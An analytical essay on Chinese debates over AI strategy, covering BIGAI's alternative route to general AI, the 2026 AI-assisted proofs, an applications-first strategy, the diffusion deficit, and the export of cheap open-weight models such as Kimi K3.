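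Zeng's team builds "spiking" networks that imitate these pulses. Because their parts are mostly idle, these networks could use much less power. Supporters also hope to reduce catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Xu Bo, who heads the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and the neuroscientist Pu Muming think methods closer to biology could improve or replace backpropagation, which needs a lot of compute. They present this as a way to help large models progress toward general AI.

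Embodied AI systems learn by acting through a real or simulated body. A robot that drops a cup, for example, learns something about grip that it could not have learned from a description of cups. CSET researchers list four reasons for Chinese interest in this approach: physical surroundings tie the system's ideas to reality, supply limitless data, and let it learn without a teacher, and one machine can share what it learns with others. Limitless data fits poorly with Zhu's slogan, however, because embodied AI may need even more data than language models do, collected in a different way.

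### What Zhu's institute has built

By the time CSET profiled it, BIGAI had chosen not to build very large language models and had recruited about 30 leading scientists from American and British research universities. Zhu told senior state bodies that the project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. He also started special classes in general AI at Peking and Tsinghua universities in 2021.

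The institute's best-known creation is Tong Tong, which it introduced in 2024 as the world's first general AI agent. Tong Tong appears as a three- or four-year-old girl in a simulated world. Beijing's city government mentioned the agent in its 2024 work report, according to the institute's July 2026 brochure.

Zhu describes such an agent with three sets of quantities, C, U and V. C is the cognitive architecture, which the agent uses to reason, learn and decide. U covers what the agent understands about its surroundings and can do in them. V is its values, which give it reasons to act. The institute's own Tong Test examines both abilities and values. For example, a tester might show the agent a baby crying on the floor. The agent would need the right abilities to work out that something is wrong and the right values to try to help without being asked.

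This is a coherent research programme, but the public evidence that it leads to general AI is thin. The main account in English is a March 2025 feature in *Science*, which BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* reproduces. BIGAI and Peking University supported the feature, so it is closer to promotion than to independent reporting. Tong Tong's developers built its simulated world and also wrote the test. Tasks in a simulated room are also far easier than those in a real kitchen.

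One result supports the "small data" half of the slogan. In May 2024, Peking University (北京大学) announced that a system from Zhu's team had learned from a small sample and beaten high scorers on an IQ-type test. That is impressive, but the test is a narrow task, and Zhu still needs to show that one system can do big tasks with small data.

Zhu's emphasis on values also has political appeal. Hannas and colleagues think Chinese leaders worry that large models are hard to control and censor, and would find an AI with built-in socialist values reassuring. Zhu told the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell in 2023 that developers could keep a new agent in a "cage" and widen its permissions as it proved safe. He thinks people could control an agent better if they understood its architecture. That is plausible, but somebody would still have to choose the right values and specify them correctly.

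### The mathematical results of 2026

In May 2026 a commentary in Caixin described the "brute-force era" of AI as "hitting a wall". Caixin's *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026) presents Zhu's C, U and V as the basis for a second growth curve and claims that large models have nearly exhausted the first. AI results in mathematics strongly contradict the forecast that large models were near their limit.

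On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Alpöge wrote the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step.

Independent experts certified the proof within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how they confirmed that the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, and that it proves exactly that statement. They then ran the proof through several checking programs, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

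Two weeks later, OpenAI published an internal model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere can be matched to it smoothly, without creases. The model found a counterexample, and Lean accepted the central theorem, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

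Zhu's claim that large models lack mathematical reasoning is therefore wrong about the systems of 2026. His comparison of these models to parrots is outdated too. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled his post on the Riemann proof "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis". The results also count against the claim by Hannas and colleagues in January 2025 that step-by-step reasoning techniques had not made up for the lack of a core "reasoning engine". At the time they could cite an abstract puzzle test on which people scored about 80% and the best AI systems about 30%. GPT-5.5 now scores 79% on a harder successor to that test.

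A defender of Zhu could point to the human help in AI-assisted mathematics. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, while Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. OpenAI's model also had human ideas to build on. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) recognised one of the model's two routes as part of a programme Morrison had helped develop.

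But mathematicians build on each other's ideas all the time, and nobody concludes that they can't reason. The help was also often slight. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta report that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

Another defence, which has some merit, is that these systems are no longer the large models Zhu criticised. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) calls Claude a large language model, but developers now add reinforcement learning, long chains of reasoning and tools such as Lean. Zhu said that size alone would not be enough, and the 2026 results don't refute that. If he claims only this, however, most of his disagreement with American labs disappears, because they also stopped relying on size alone.

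The results don't prove that large models will reach general AI. A proof is unusually easy to check, so a system can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. Managers, nurses and diplomats rarely get such clear feedback. But one of Zhu's main reasons for saying this route can't lead to general AI has failed, and his other reasons now need more evidence than they did in 2025.

The same results make China's strategic choice harder, because they weaken the scientific case for leaving the American approach and give China more reason to fear being behind on it.

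### Cost, learning and the physical world

Zhu's complaint about cost has held up best. Caixin quotes the manager of a Shanghai incubator with ties to BIGAI, who points out that the human brain runs on about 20 watts. Over 20 years, the brain uses roughly 3,500 kilowatt-hours. Sun Ninghui described a training run in which ten thousand chips each draw 700 watts for 75 days. That run uses 12.6 million kilowatt-hours, not counting cooling, or about 3,600 times as much as the brain uses in 20 years.

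The comparison somewhat overstates the brain's efficiency. A developer can train a model once and then serve millions of people with it, while every human has to learn from the beginning, using a brain that evolved over a very long time. Still, the gap is so large that a much more efficient method must be physically possible.

Developers can improve efficiency without abandoning large language models. Zhu welcomed DeepSeek's January 2025 release because it matched leading models with far less compute, but DeepSeek did this by using better algorithms in a large language model. Miao and colleagues (2024), who studied China's lag behind the United States in language models, recommend continuing to develop them, with more energy-efficient computing and models for particular fields.

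Continual learning is a more open question. A standard language model stops changing when its training ends. Developers let it keep notes, search documents and work through long files, but these only give it more to read. Retraining can teach it something lasting, but it costs money and risks making the model forget things it had learned. The theorem proofs don't settle whether these methods are good enough, because Claude worked with Alpöge for months and Alpöge presumably supplied much of the continuity himself. A household robot would have to adapt to its home without that kind of expert help.

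The proofs show even less about the physical world, because knowing geometry doesn't enable a machine to fold a shirt. An alternative route would also suit China best in the physical world, because China can collect experience from its many industrial robots. But Zhang Yaqin and Zhang Hongjiang both expect large models to run the robots. If they are right, embodied AI will extend the large-model route, and China will still need much the same chips.

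### A second route as insurance

The best case for Zhu's programme is that it diversifies AI research, which is useful even if he is wrong. Hannas and colleagues warn against a research "monoculture", in which everyone depends on one method and has no alternative if it stalls. They quote François Chollet, then a Google researcher, who complained that large language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room".

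Suppose there is a 20% chance that large models stall short of general AI, and a 10% chance that Zhu's kind of method works if they do. The chance that large models stall and his method succeeds is then 2%. If general AI is worth a hundred times what the research costs, the expected return is twice the cost. These numbers are invented, and the mathematical results probably lower the 20% figure. But the calculation shows why even a sceptic might fund BIGAI. The sceptic would still give it far less than half the national budget, because ten times the money would not make success ten times as likely.

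What China gives up by pursuing a second route depends on the resources that route uses. Huawei can't meet Chinese demand for AI chips, so a large experiment on an unproven design takes computing time away from developers who are trying to catch up. Early work on spiking networks or learning from small samples needs few chips and mostly takes up scientists' time, while large robot simulations need many more chips. China can try a wide range of ideas at small scale, where most fail, and then be much stricter about which ones get a big cluster.

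An idea becomes more expensive to pursue if it succeeds. Neural networks themselves were a minority interest until researchers had enough data and computing power to show what they could do. A promising alternative may also need a large trial before anyone believes in it, and China would then face the same chip shortage.

American and British researchers are looking for alternatives too. The Caixin commentary cites David Silver as evidence that the field is moving toward Zhu's approach. Silver led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind and has raised $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a company that relies on reinforcement learning instead of human data. He is also a competitor, and export controls don't keep him from buying Nvidia's best chips.

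The Chinese businesses around BIGAI are more modest. According to Caixin's AI-generated summary, the Shanghai incubator opened in August 2025 to support start-ups for the period after language models, and it predicts a new kind of general AI by 2030. Some of its companies work on proteins, 3D modelling and railway inspection. Another makes RAGFlow, a tool that finds relevant documents and passes them to a large language model.

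## Huang Ping's case for parity through applications

Huang Ping, an associate professor of public policy at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, argued in a September 2025 essay for the journal Greater Bay Area Review that China should concentrate on turning existing inventions into cheap, reliable products. He thinks China is worst at making breakthroughs, while Zhu Songchun wants the state to fund a search for the next one. Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* presents Huang's essay in a lightly edited machine translation.

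Many Chinese commentators share Huang's general view. Caixin's *The U.S.-China AI Competition Has Entered Deep Waters* (2026), for example, describes the two countries as playing "distinctly different games", with China relying on its large market and factories. Huang's essay is more useful than most because he also lists things China should stop doing.

### Three stages and a stalemate

Huang thinks the stakes are enormous. He calls AI the future "operating system" of human society, and he reads the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 as a bid for undisputed dominance through control of chips and models. He divides the rivalry so far into three stages:

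- **2012 to 2019:** The United States laid the technical foundations, and Nvidia supplied the chips. Chinese companies followed closely, using American chips and free American software for jobs such as assessing financial risk and recommending products to shoppers.
- **2020 to 2023:** ChatGPT turned large language models into a mass product, and Nvidia's A100 and H100 took over 80% of the market for high-end chips. American developers kept adding compute to improve general models, while Chinese ones built AI into particular industries.
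- **2024 onward:** DeepSeek released its V2 model, which Huang says matched the best closed models and cost much less to run. Chinese AI chips improved, and humanoid robots began to enter commercial use.

He concludes that the United States is no longer a generation ahead. In his view, the two countries now have the same generation of technology but differ in "performance and ecosystem", and neither can overwhelm the other soon. He calls this a stalemate (相持) and expects a long tug-of-war.

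Huang's evidence on chips is weak. He says Huawei's Ascend 910B reached about 90% of the A100's performance when serving models. But the A100 belongs to the second stage in his own chronology, and Nvidia was already selling its successor by then. Chinese practitioners put Ascend two generations behind in July 2026, which contradicts his view that the contest is within one generation.

Robots are a doubtful example too. Huang cites the Walker X, made by the Shenzhen company UBTECH. Hao Chen of Harvard, who studied UBTECH with Meg Rithmire of Harvard Business School, said in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen* that the company's robots had made some progress but still needed much improvement.

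The case for a stalemate is stronger in language models. Stanford HAI called the gap in top models "effectively closed" in 2026, according to Fortune (2026), although CAISI's harder tests suggested a lag of about eight months. Even there, "stalemate" is slightly misleading because it implies that a country can keep its position without making progress. Kimi K3's quick fall in the rankings suggests that China has to keep improving its models quickly just to stay level.

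### The Needham question

Huang thinks China is relatively weak at original, "0 to 1" breakthroughs but strong at going from "1 to 10", which means scaling up and selling what already exists.

Joseph Needham, a British biochemist who became a historian of Chinese science, asked why modern science arose in the West rather than in China, even though China had for centuries been better at applying knowledge of nature to practical needs. Huang favours the answer of Wu Guosheng, a philosopher of science at Tsinghua University, who argues that China had a very strong tradition of learning for practical use but lacked the spirit of "knowledge for its own sake". Huang adds that many Chinese researchers still look for useful knowledge more than truth. He doesn't think this makes them worse scholars, but he believes original discoveries usually come from people who aren't looking for a use.

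The economist Justin Yifu Lin blamed incentives instead. In his view, the imperial civil service examinations were so formal and hierarchical that they held back people who might have innovated. Huang Yasheng, a professor at MIT, has developed this explanation in recent years.

If the weakness comes from incentives rather than from an outlook people acquire growing up, it should fade when they leave China to work elsewhere. Qiu Bing, a Chinese journalist, reported in a July 2026 commentary that about 38% of top AI researchers in 2024 had taken their first degree in China, while about 59% worked for American institutions. The commentator Xi Chunying notes that many Chinese graduates went on to American doctorates and then to laboratories such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Evidently, many people educated in China contribute to frontier research when they work in American laboratories.

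That favours incentives, but not decisively, because people who emigrate are not typical. A defender of Wu could also say that laboratory culture is what matters. But laboratory culture is hard to separate from incentives, and a country can reform its laboratories faster than its civilisation.

The history of AI is also evidence against the idea that breakthroughs need a love of truth for its own sake. Companies that expected to make money produced most of the American breakthroughs on Huang's list.

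There is direct evidence of bad incentives. Besides the pressure to publish that Xu Chenggang criticised, Chinese researchers face barriers between universities and industry. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua, complained in 2021 that although professors could take temporary jobs in industry, universities often refused to take people back from companies. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu 2025) cites later Chinese surveys and articles that describe similar barriers. Incentives therefore seem the better explanation for AI, even if they are not for the seventeenth century.

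If the weakness is cultural, money for basic research will mostly be wasted for a long time, but if incentives cause it, China could get much more from the same money by changing the rules. Huang can still argue that reform is too slow to keep up with the race, but that argument is about the next few years rather than Chinese civilisation.

### "Not losing" and how to do it

Huang says that the United States wants to win and that China should aim for "not losing" (不输), which would in effect be a win. This follows from the stakes he describes, because if Washington wants dominance, a draw is enough to deny it.

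Huang wants China to keep pace with the United States in the most urgent technologies, but he explicitly rejects seeking parity in every sector, and elsewhere he asks only that China not be "left behind". Sinification's summary of his goal as approximate parity is therefore accurate only for those urgent technologies. He also thinks China should be guided by cooperation rather than by an effort to crush its opponent.

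#### Less money for basic research

Huang warns against spending too much on basic research. He says anxiety about foreign "chokepoints" has made officials generous with funding, and people have obtained large sums for applied projects by calling them basic research. Much of the work went no further than papers. This is a complaint about incentives, which fits poorly with his cultural explanation.

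He also argues that nobody can seal off basic science. Anyone can read a published paper, even though Washington blocks technologies. But the best American models are mostly closed, and companies can keep the methods behind them secret. Chinese developers can recover some of that knowledge through distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* notes that Anthropic reported large-scale distillation by three Chinese labs, including DeepSeek. It describes distillation as only part of the explanation for the labs' success, because they have also published genuine innovations.

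#### The state as customer

Huang thinks the state should help mainly by buying AI products. Officials should let the market choose technologies, and state-owned companies should not crowd out private ones. Hospitals, schools, transport systems, energy companies and the defence industry should try out AI products, including immature ones. Developers would get customers and feedback, and could move from prototypes to mass production sooner.

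Some of this is already happening. The Economist cited an estimate that the state accounts for roughly half of demand for DeepSeek's model. Chinese hospitals use it to organise patient records, and police use it to help find missing people.

The danger is that officials buy AI to please their superiors, and developers learn to satisfy officials. Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* makes the related point that state investment can build data centers but cannot make customers willing to pay for AI services. It cites InnoLight, a Chinese supplier of optical parts for AI infrastructure. In the first half of 2026, InnoLight's overseas revenue more than tripled, while its revenue in mainland China rose by only 7.7%. These figures suggest that the biggest customers are still abroad, though one supplier's accounts don't prove that Chinese demand is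 weak.

#### A free hand for local governments

Huang also wants Beijing to trust the "entrepreneurial spirit" of local governments. He quotes Wang Chuanfu, the founder of the electric carmaker BYD: "Without Shenzhen, there would be no BYD." He admits that officials with a free hand may become corrupt, but thinks officials who are afraid to act do more harm.

Xi Jinping, by contrast, had been growing more cautious. In July 2025, two months before Huang's essay, he asked officials whether every province should be developing AI, computing power and new energy vehicles. The computer scientist Tan Tieniu warned that copying the same projects everywhere could leave behind overcapacity and bad debts.

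In BYD's industry, local support helped create world-class carmakers, but it also kept many competitors in business. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that total profits in the electric vehicle sector fell by 33% between 2017 and 2024. Huang partly avoids this problem by asking for freedom especially in the three richest clusters, around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta. But he doesn't explain how the central government would stop other provinces from following.

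### Does China spread technology well?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, agrees with Huang that using a technology widely can matter more than inventing it, but he has almost the opposite view of China. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), he argues that people overrate China because they look at its inventions. *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, defines a diffusion deficit as being good at producing new technology but bad at spreading it. A country with this deficit is less likely to sustain its rise.

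The theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and need other changes before their benefits appear. Factories, for example, had to reorganise to benefit from electricity. Ding's main historical case is the United States between 1870 and 1914. In his account, it grew faster than Britain and Germany because it used machine tools across almost all branches of industry, not because it dominated new sectors such as chemicals.

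That history supports Huang's case because it shows a country rising without making the most important inventions, but Ding's evidence on China does not. In 2018 more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate, and cloud services are one of the main ways small companies get AI. A 2020 report found that fewer than one in ten small and medium-sized Chinese firms had started projects to improve their business with data-based predictions. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding also points to a shortage of skilled staff, weak links between universities and industry, and censorship rules that make it harder to release language models.

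Ding and Huang partly judge success by different standards, and a country could do very well by Huang's and badly by Ding's. Huang's examples of success are high-speed rail, mobile payments and electric cars, which a few strong organisations can build and sell to everyone. Ding accepts that China is good at some of these but doubts that they are typical. He asks whether a small parts supplier or a provincial clinic changes how it works.

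#### The figures for 2025 and 2026

Much of Ding's evidence predates ChatGPT. CSIS sets several newer surveys side by side, and they disagree about who is ahead:

| Survey | What it counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 65% | 83% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Respondents using AI for work | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) |
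| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 26.3% | 15.4% |

The SAS survey is the most favourable to China, though it also found American organisations slightly ahead in fully implementing the technology. Microsoft's figures, the least favourable, probably undercount Chinese use. Microsoft bases its estimates partly on data from Windows devices and then adjusts for other devices, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). Its coverage is also limited in parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

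Microsoft's 15.4% implies about 150 million Chinese users, but Chinese figures are higher. TechNode (2026) reports that dedicated AI apps had 499 million monthly users in China in May 2026, up 85.4% in a year, which implies about 269 million in May 2025. If all of them were of working age, the Chinese share would have been about 27%, roughly the same as Microsoft's American figure. Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) gives an even higher official figure of 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, or 42.8% of the population.

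People can use an app without changing how they work. The Chinese apps' users opened them an average of 93 times a month and spent 183 minutes in them, or about two minutes each time. That is long enough to ask a question, but it probably doesn't change how an office works. The American lead isn't impressive either, since Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranks the United States only 21st in the world for AI diffusion, at 31.3% in early 2026.

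China's lead is clearest in factories. It had just over two million industrial robots operating in 2024, compared with 394,000 in the United States. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, summarises a RAND study of AI developers, which found Chinese firms more involved in robotics, manufacturing, transport and energy, and American firms more concentrated in software, health care, research and cybersecurity. However, the study shows only what developers are trying to sell, and many industrial robots repeat fixed movements with little AI.

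Data on AI inside Chinese factories is less reliable. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* put adoption above 30% among larger manufacturers in August 2026. At the industry ministry's model "lighthouse" factories, AI had reached more than 70% of business activities in 2025, according to China Innovation Watch. Governments choose model factories because they are unusual, so this figure is unlikely to be typical. Neither figure covers small firms, where Ding's deficit should be largest.

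Public opinion may help China, because people who welcome a technology are easier to train in it. Semafor's *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'* (2025) reported that 54% of Chinese respondents in a 2025 Edelman survey embraced greater use of AI, compared with 17% of Americans.

The diffusion deficit Ding described has therefore probably disappeared among consumers. It may well persist among small businesses, since there is no good recent data showing otherwise. CSIS concludes that it is unclear whether China has an advantage in diffusion, which is a serious problem for Huang because his strategy depends on one.

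### Chinese doubts about the hype

Some Chinese experts think AI applications are overrated. Mei Hong, a Peking University professor and former president of the China Computer Federation, complains that people take isolated successes, ignore the conditions that made them possible, and promise the same results everywhere. If Mei is right, going from 1 to 10 involves much more than copying. For example, a model might find faults in a steel mill that has clean data and a team of engineers on site, but be useless to a mill with old sensors and no engineers.

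Fu's survey of sceptics also includes Sun Weimin, chief engineer of China's internet regulator, who said in April 2025 that large models were still some distance from being real production tools. Models have improved much since then, so his remark is more dated than Mei's, which is about how people generalise from a good example.

The economist Wu Xiaoying compares AI to the Solow paradox, named after Robert Solow's observation that computers seemed to be everywhere except in the productivity figures. China has had a similar experience. Ding cites estimates that growth in its productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, fell from 2.8% a year before the global financial crisis to 0.7% in the decade after it, even as mobile payments and high-speed rail spread. Growth slowed in other countries too, and might have been even lower without the new technology. But these applications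 did not prevent the slowdown, which matters because the leadership wants AI mainly for growth.

### What a rival can withhold

Huang's argument resembles the theory of comparative advantage, in which a country specialises in what it does relatively well and buys the rest. Sinification traces the argument to Lin's economics. The approach works only if others will sell what the country needs, and Washington restricts sales of the chips that AI applications run on.

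Huang warns that "technological nationalism" would hurt China more than the United States, because foreign buyers often reject products labelled "Chinese AI" but seldom reject American ones. He therefore argues that China should open itself "unilaterally", with joint research, local partners and shared ownership abroad. This could help Chinese companies sell their products, but it gives Washington no particular reason to sell them better chips.

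Beijing did not follow this advice when it had the chance. American rules announced in January 2026 could have given Chinese companies 890,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, more than double the number that Chinese manufacturers were expected to make that year, according to TIME. Brookings reports that Beijing limited the imports to protect its own chip industry. That choice slowed applications in the short run, but it is understandable because Washington could restrict sales again.

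The shortage affects applications directly because every answer a model gives uses compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to virtual employees and points out that the number a country can run depends on its chips. RAND estimated that the United States had about ten times as much compute as China. Since China has about four times as many people, that would leave it with roughly a fortieth as much per person. Chinese developers get more out of each chip, for instance by storing a model's numbers less precisely, which can halve the memory it needs, but American developers can do the same.

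Withholding models would do less damage. Nobody can take back an open-weight model that a hospital has already downloaded, and China now makes good open-weight models itself. A model a few months behind the frontier is adequate for sorting patient records.

It may not be adequate for everything. Asia Times points out that adoption is always "adoption of something", which somebody still has to invent. Chen thinks diffusion will decide the contest, but he also calls frontier models arguably the most important upstream factor. He expects robots to need new kinds of model that understand distance and movement. If American labs build those first and keep them closed, China's factories could be unable to buy the software they need.

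Cybersecurity is a harder problem still for Huang's argument. A country that puts AI into its hospitals, power grid and factories gives attackers more targets, and the best American models are much better than Chinese ones at exploiting software flaws. If AI also begins to speed up its own development, as some researchers expect, a country slightly behind might fall much further behind. Huang's rule that China must keep pace in the most urgent technologies would cover both dangers, but only if those technologies include frontier models. Keeping up with frontier models takes many of the chips and engineers he wants to use for applications.

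## Di Dongsheng's case for winning third countries with cheap open models

Di Dongsheng, a professor of international relations at Renmin University in Beijing, thinks customers outside China will decide the contest, whereas Huang Ping's strategy depends mainly on customers inside China. In *China's AI Strategy*, which Sinification translated from a September 2025 essay, Di argues that American companies are chasing a breakthrough that may never come, and that the investment bubble funding it will burst. He says China should meanwhile get as many countries as possible to adopt its AI, "even at a loss if necessary". Di often meets officials from the state planning agency and several ministries, so people in government may well know his views, but the essay isn't official policy.

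### Immortals and craftsmen

Di compares American AI developers to Daoists seeking immortality. The developers expect general-purpose language models to suddenly become enlightened, match the best experts in every field, and then improve themselves faster and faster. He thinks the models' capability may instead keep approaching this goal without ever reaching it.

Di describes Chinese AI as more like an experienced craftsman. He says companies use it in mines, ports, hospitals and workshops, and earn their money from customers rather than by telling stories to investors. His main example is MegaRobo, a profitable robotics firm he visited, where two robotic arms in the factory café can make a thousand drinks a day. One visit is weak evidence about a whole industry. It also tells us little about companies such as DeepSeek, which his foreign strategy relies on and which he admits are following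 the Americans into general-purpose AI.

Di thinks DeepSeek differs from its American rivals mainly in giving its models away. He says American companies generally keep their models closed while Chinese ones "uniformly" choose openness. "Uniformly" is too strong, because ByteDance has kept its best models closed, but most well-known Chinese start-ups do release their weights.

### Encircling the cities

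Di likens this openness to Mao Zedong's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside" (农村包围城市). In the Chinese civil war, the Communists built up their strength in rural areas, where their enemies were weak, before taking on the cities. In Di's version, American companies hold the cities, and the countryside is the developers and countries that can't afford closed American models or don't want to depend on them. By offering them a free ride, China wins them over and keeps American companies from becoming monopolies.

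Di wants China to use state subsidies, financial support and diplomatic pressure. Besides language models, he wants it to export products including self-driving cars, household robots, and teaching, surgical and even military systems. He argues that Chinese companies should capture markets early, at the lowest possible cost, and worry about profits later. His precedent is Chinese manufacturing, which made industrial goods much cheaper worldwide over thirty years. He doesn't say how large the losses might be, how long the state should cover them, or which countries should come first.

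Di would accept losses because he thinks data and cash flow may be the "decisive factors." More than six billion people live outside China and the United States, and he expects the country whose AI learns and earns money from them to improve faster.

The comparison with Mao is weakest here. The villages supplied Mao's army with food and soldiers, but people who download a free model and run it on their own computers don't send China any data or money.

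### The mechanism

Di doesn't set out the mechanism in full, but it seems to need four steps:

1. **Free models attract developers.** A programmer in Nairobi can download an open-weight model without a contract or anyone's permission. This fails if closed models are so much better that they are worth paying for, or if American companies give away good models too.
2. **Developers build on them.** They adapt a model to a local language or a particular job, and write software around it. Moving to another model then costs them work. It may not cost much, though, because many programs can switch models with a few changed lines of code.
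3. **Use brings data and standards.** Chinese companies learn what foreign users need, and Chinese technical formats become the normal ones. But only online services and connected devices send data back, so downloads alone won't achieve this.
4. **The rival's prices fall.** American companies earn less and have less to spend on their next models. This fails if their best customers keep paying for the best model. Low prices also hurt the Chinese developers who set them, and those developers have less money to begin with.

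The free model is best understood as an advertisement for the other things on Di's list. A hospital that uses a Chinese model could plausibly go on to buy a Chinese diagnostic system, for example. But the strategy depends on these later sales, and Di gives no evidence of how often they follow.

### Cai Cuihong's version

In her August 2026 interview with Guancha.cn, Cai Cuihong discussed measures Washington was then considering against Chinese models, such as putting their developers on the Entity List or stopping American firms from hosting them. Chinese developers are currently trying to catch up with closed American models, which set the standard. She thinks the measures could produce the outcome Washington fears most, in which the contest centres on a worldwide ecosystem of open models and success depends on how fast a capability spreads and how many people build on it.

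She doesn't explain why a ban would have this effect. Presumably Chinese companies would work harder to win customers elsewhere, and foreign developers who saw the US ban one country's models might worry about relying on American ones. A ban could also have the opposite effect, because it would cut Chinese models off from many of the world's best programmers and give cautious companies in allied countries a reason to avoid them.

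Cai is cautious about how much China would gain. She says pressure won't necessarily make Chinese AI stronger, and that a real jump in capability would require simultaneous progress in frontier technology, basic research, industrial use and the global ecosystem. She also points out that models spread easily but chips, computing power and data remain scarce. She thinks releasing models is not enough, because China still needs more developers, more industrial uses and more trust abroad.

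Cai's advice on third countries is quite different from Di's. She wants China to be one option among several for countries such as France and Japan, rather than to pull them onto its side or replace their dependence on the United States with dependence on China. Her approach is probably also more persuasive, since a government that fears American pressure is unlikely to welcome the diplomatic pressure Di recommends.

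### Kimi K3

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI unveiled on July 16, 2026, is a good test of whether a cheap open model can compete near the frontier. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. The company said in its launch post, *Kimi K3*, that the model's overall performance "still trails" Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Outside testing supported both the boast and the admission. Artificial Analysis gave K3 57 points on its general index, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. K3 came first on a test of routine office software tasks. It also answered more factual questions correctly than its predecessor, but its hallucination rate rose from 39% to 51%.

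The price was less revolutionary. Developers pay for a model by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens of output, half as much as OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol but nearly four times the price of its own previous model. The cost of finishing a task is a better comparison, because some models use more tokens than others. These are average costs on Artificial Analysis' index:

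| Model | Weights | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $1.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $0.94 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | $0.04 |

K3 was thus only about 10% cheaper per task than a slightly better American model. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 26 times cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol, but CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In mid-2026 Chinese developers could offer a model that was very cheap or one that was close to the best, but not yet one that was both.

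"Free" also needs some qualification. Storing K3's 2.8 trillion parameters alone takes 1.4 terabytes of memory at half a byte each, as much as 18 Nvidia H100s hold. Few start-ups in poor countries own that many, so most would have to pay somebody to run the model for them. The licence may not be entirely open either. Zheng (2026), in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, counts K3 among the models released under the permissive MIT licence, but SemiAnalysis notes that the model's information page lists the licence as "other".

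By November the gap to the best American model was wide again, at least on one difficult task. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on another family of open models, includes a test in which models look for known errors in mathematical papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 77% of them. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, found 51%, and K3 found 49%. Six open-weight models together found fewer distinct errors than GPT-6 Astra alone.

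Moonshot had warned of something like this, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. The company said most open models had stayed at around one trillion parameters while their developers refined the later stages of training. If that continued, it expected open models to become more alike and fall further behind the best closed ones. Moonshot responded by making K3 much bigger, so it takes more compute to run, which helps explain why it isn't especially cheap.

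American officials also dispute how independent this progress is. On September 8, three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models and advised American firms on how to prevent it, according to *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce had already dismissed American threats of sanctions in July as relying on "groundless pretexts". If the accusation is even partly right, the open ecosystem depends on the closed models it is supposed to replace, and better defences against distillation would slow its progress.

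### Who uses Chinese open models?

Researchers use Chinese open models a great deal. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of research papers on language models, found that among 2026 papers that used a single model family, 44% used an open-weight one, and half of those used Alibaba's Qwen. Two American open-weight families, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, appeared in 1.9% and 0.7% of these papers. Researchers are unusual customers, however, because they often need to examine and alter a model, while a bank or a ministry may only want good answers.

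Programmers show a similar interest. Jin and colleagues studied GitHub, the main website for sharing code, around four American policy events between August 2022 and December 2024, including three rounds of export controls. They counted forks, the copies developers make of a project to work on it. Around these events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by an average of 0.143 per project in the Chinese group, or about one extra copy a week for every seven projects. The rise in the American group was 0.012.

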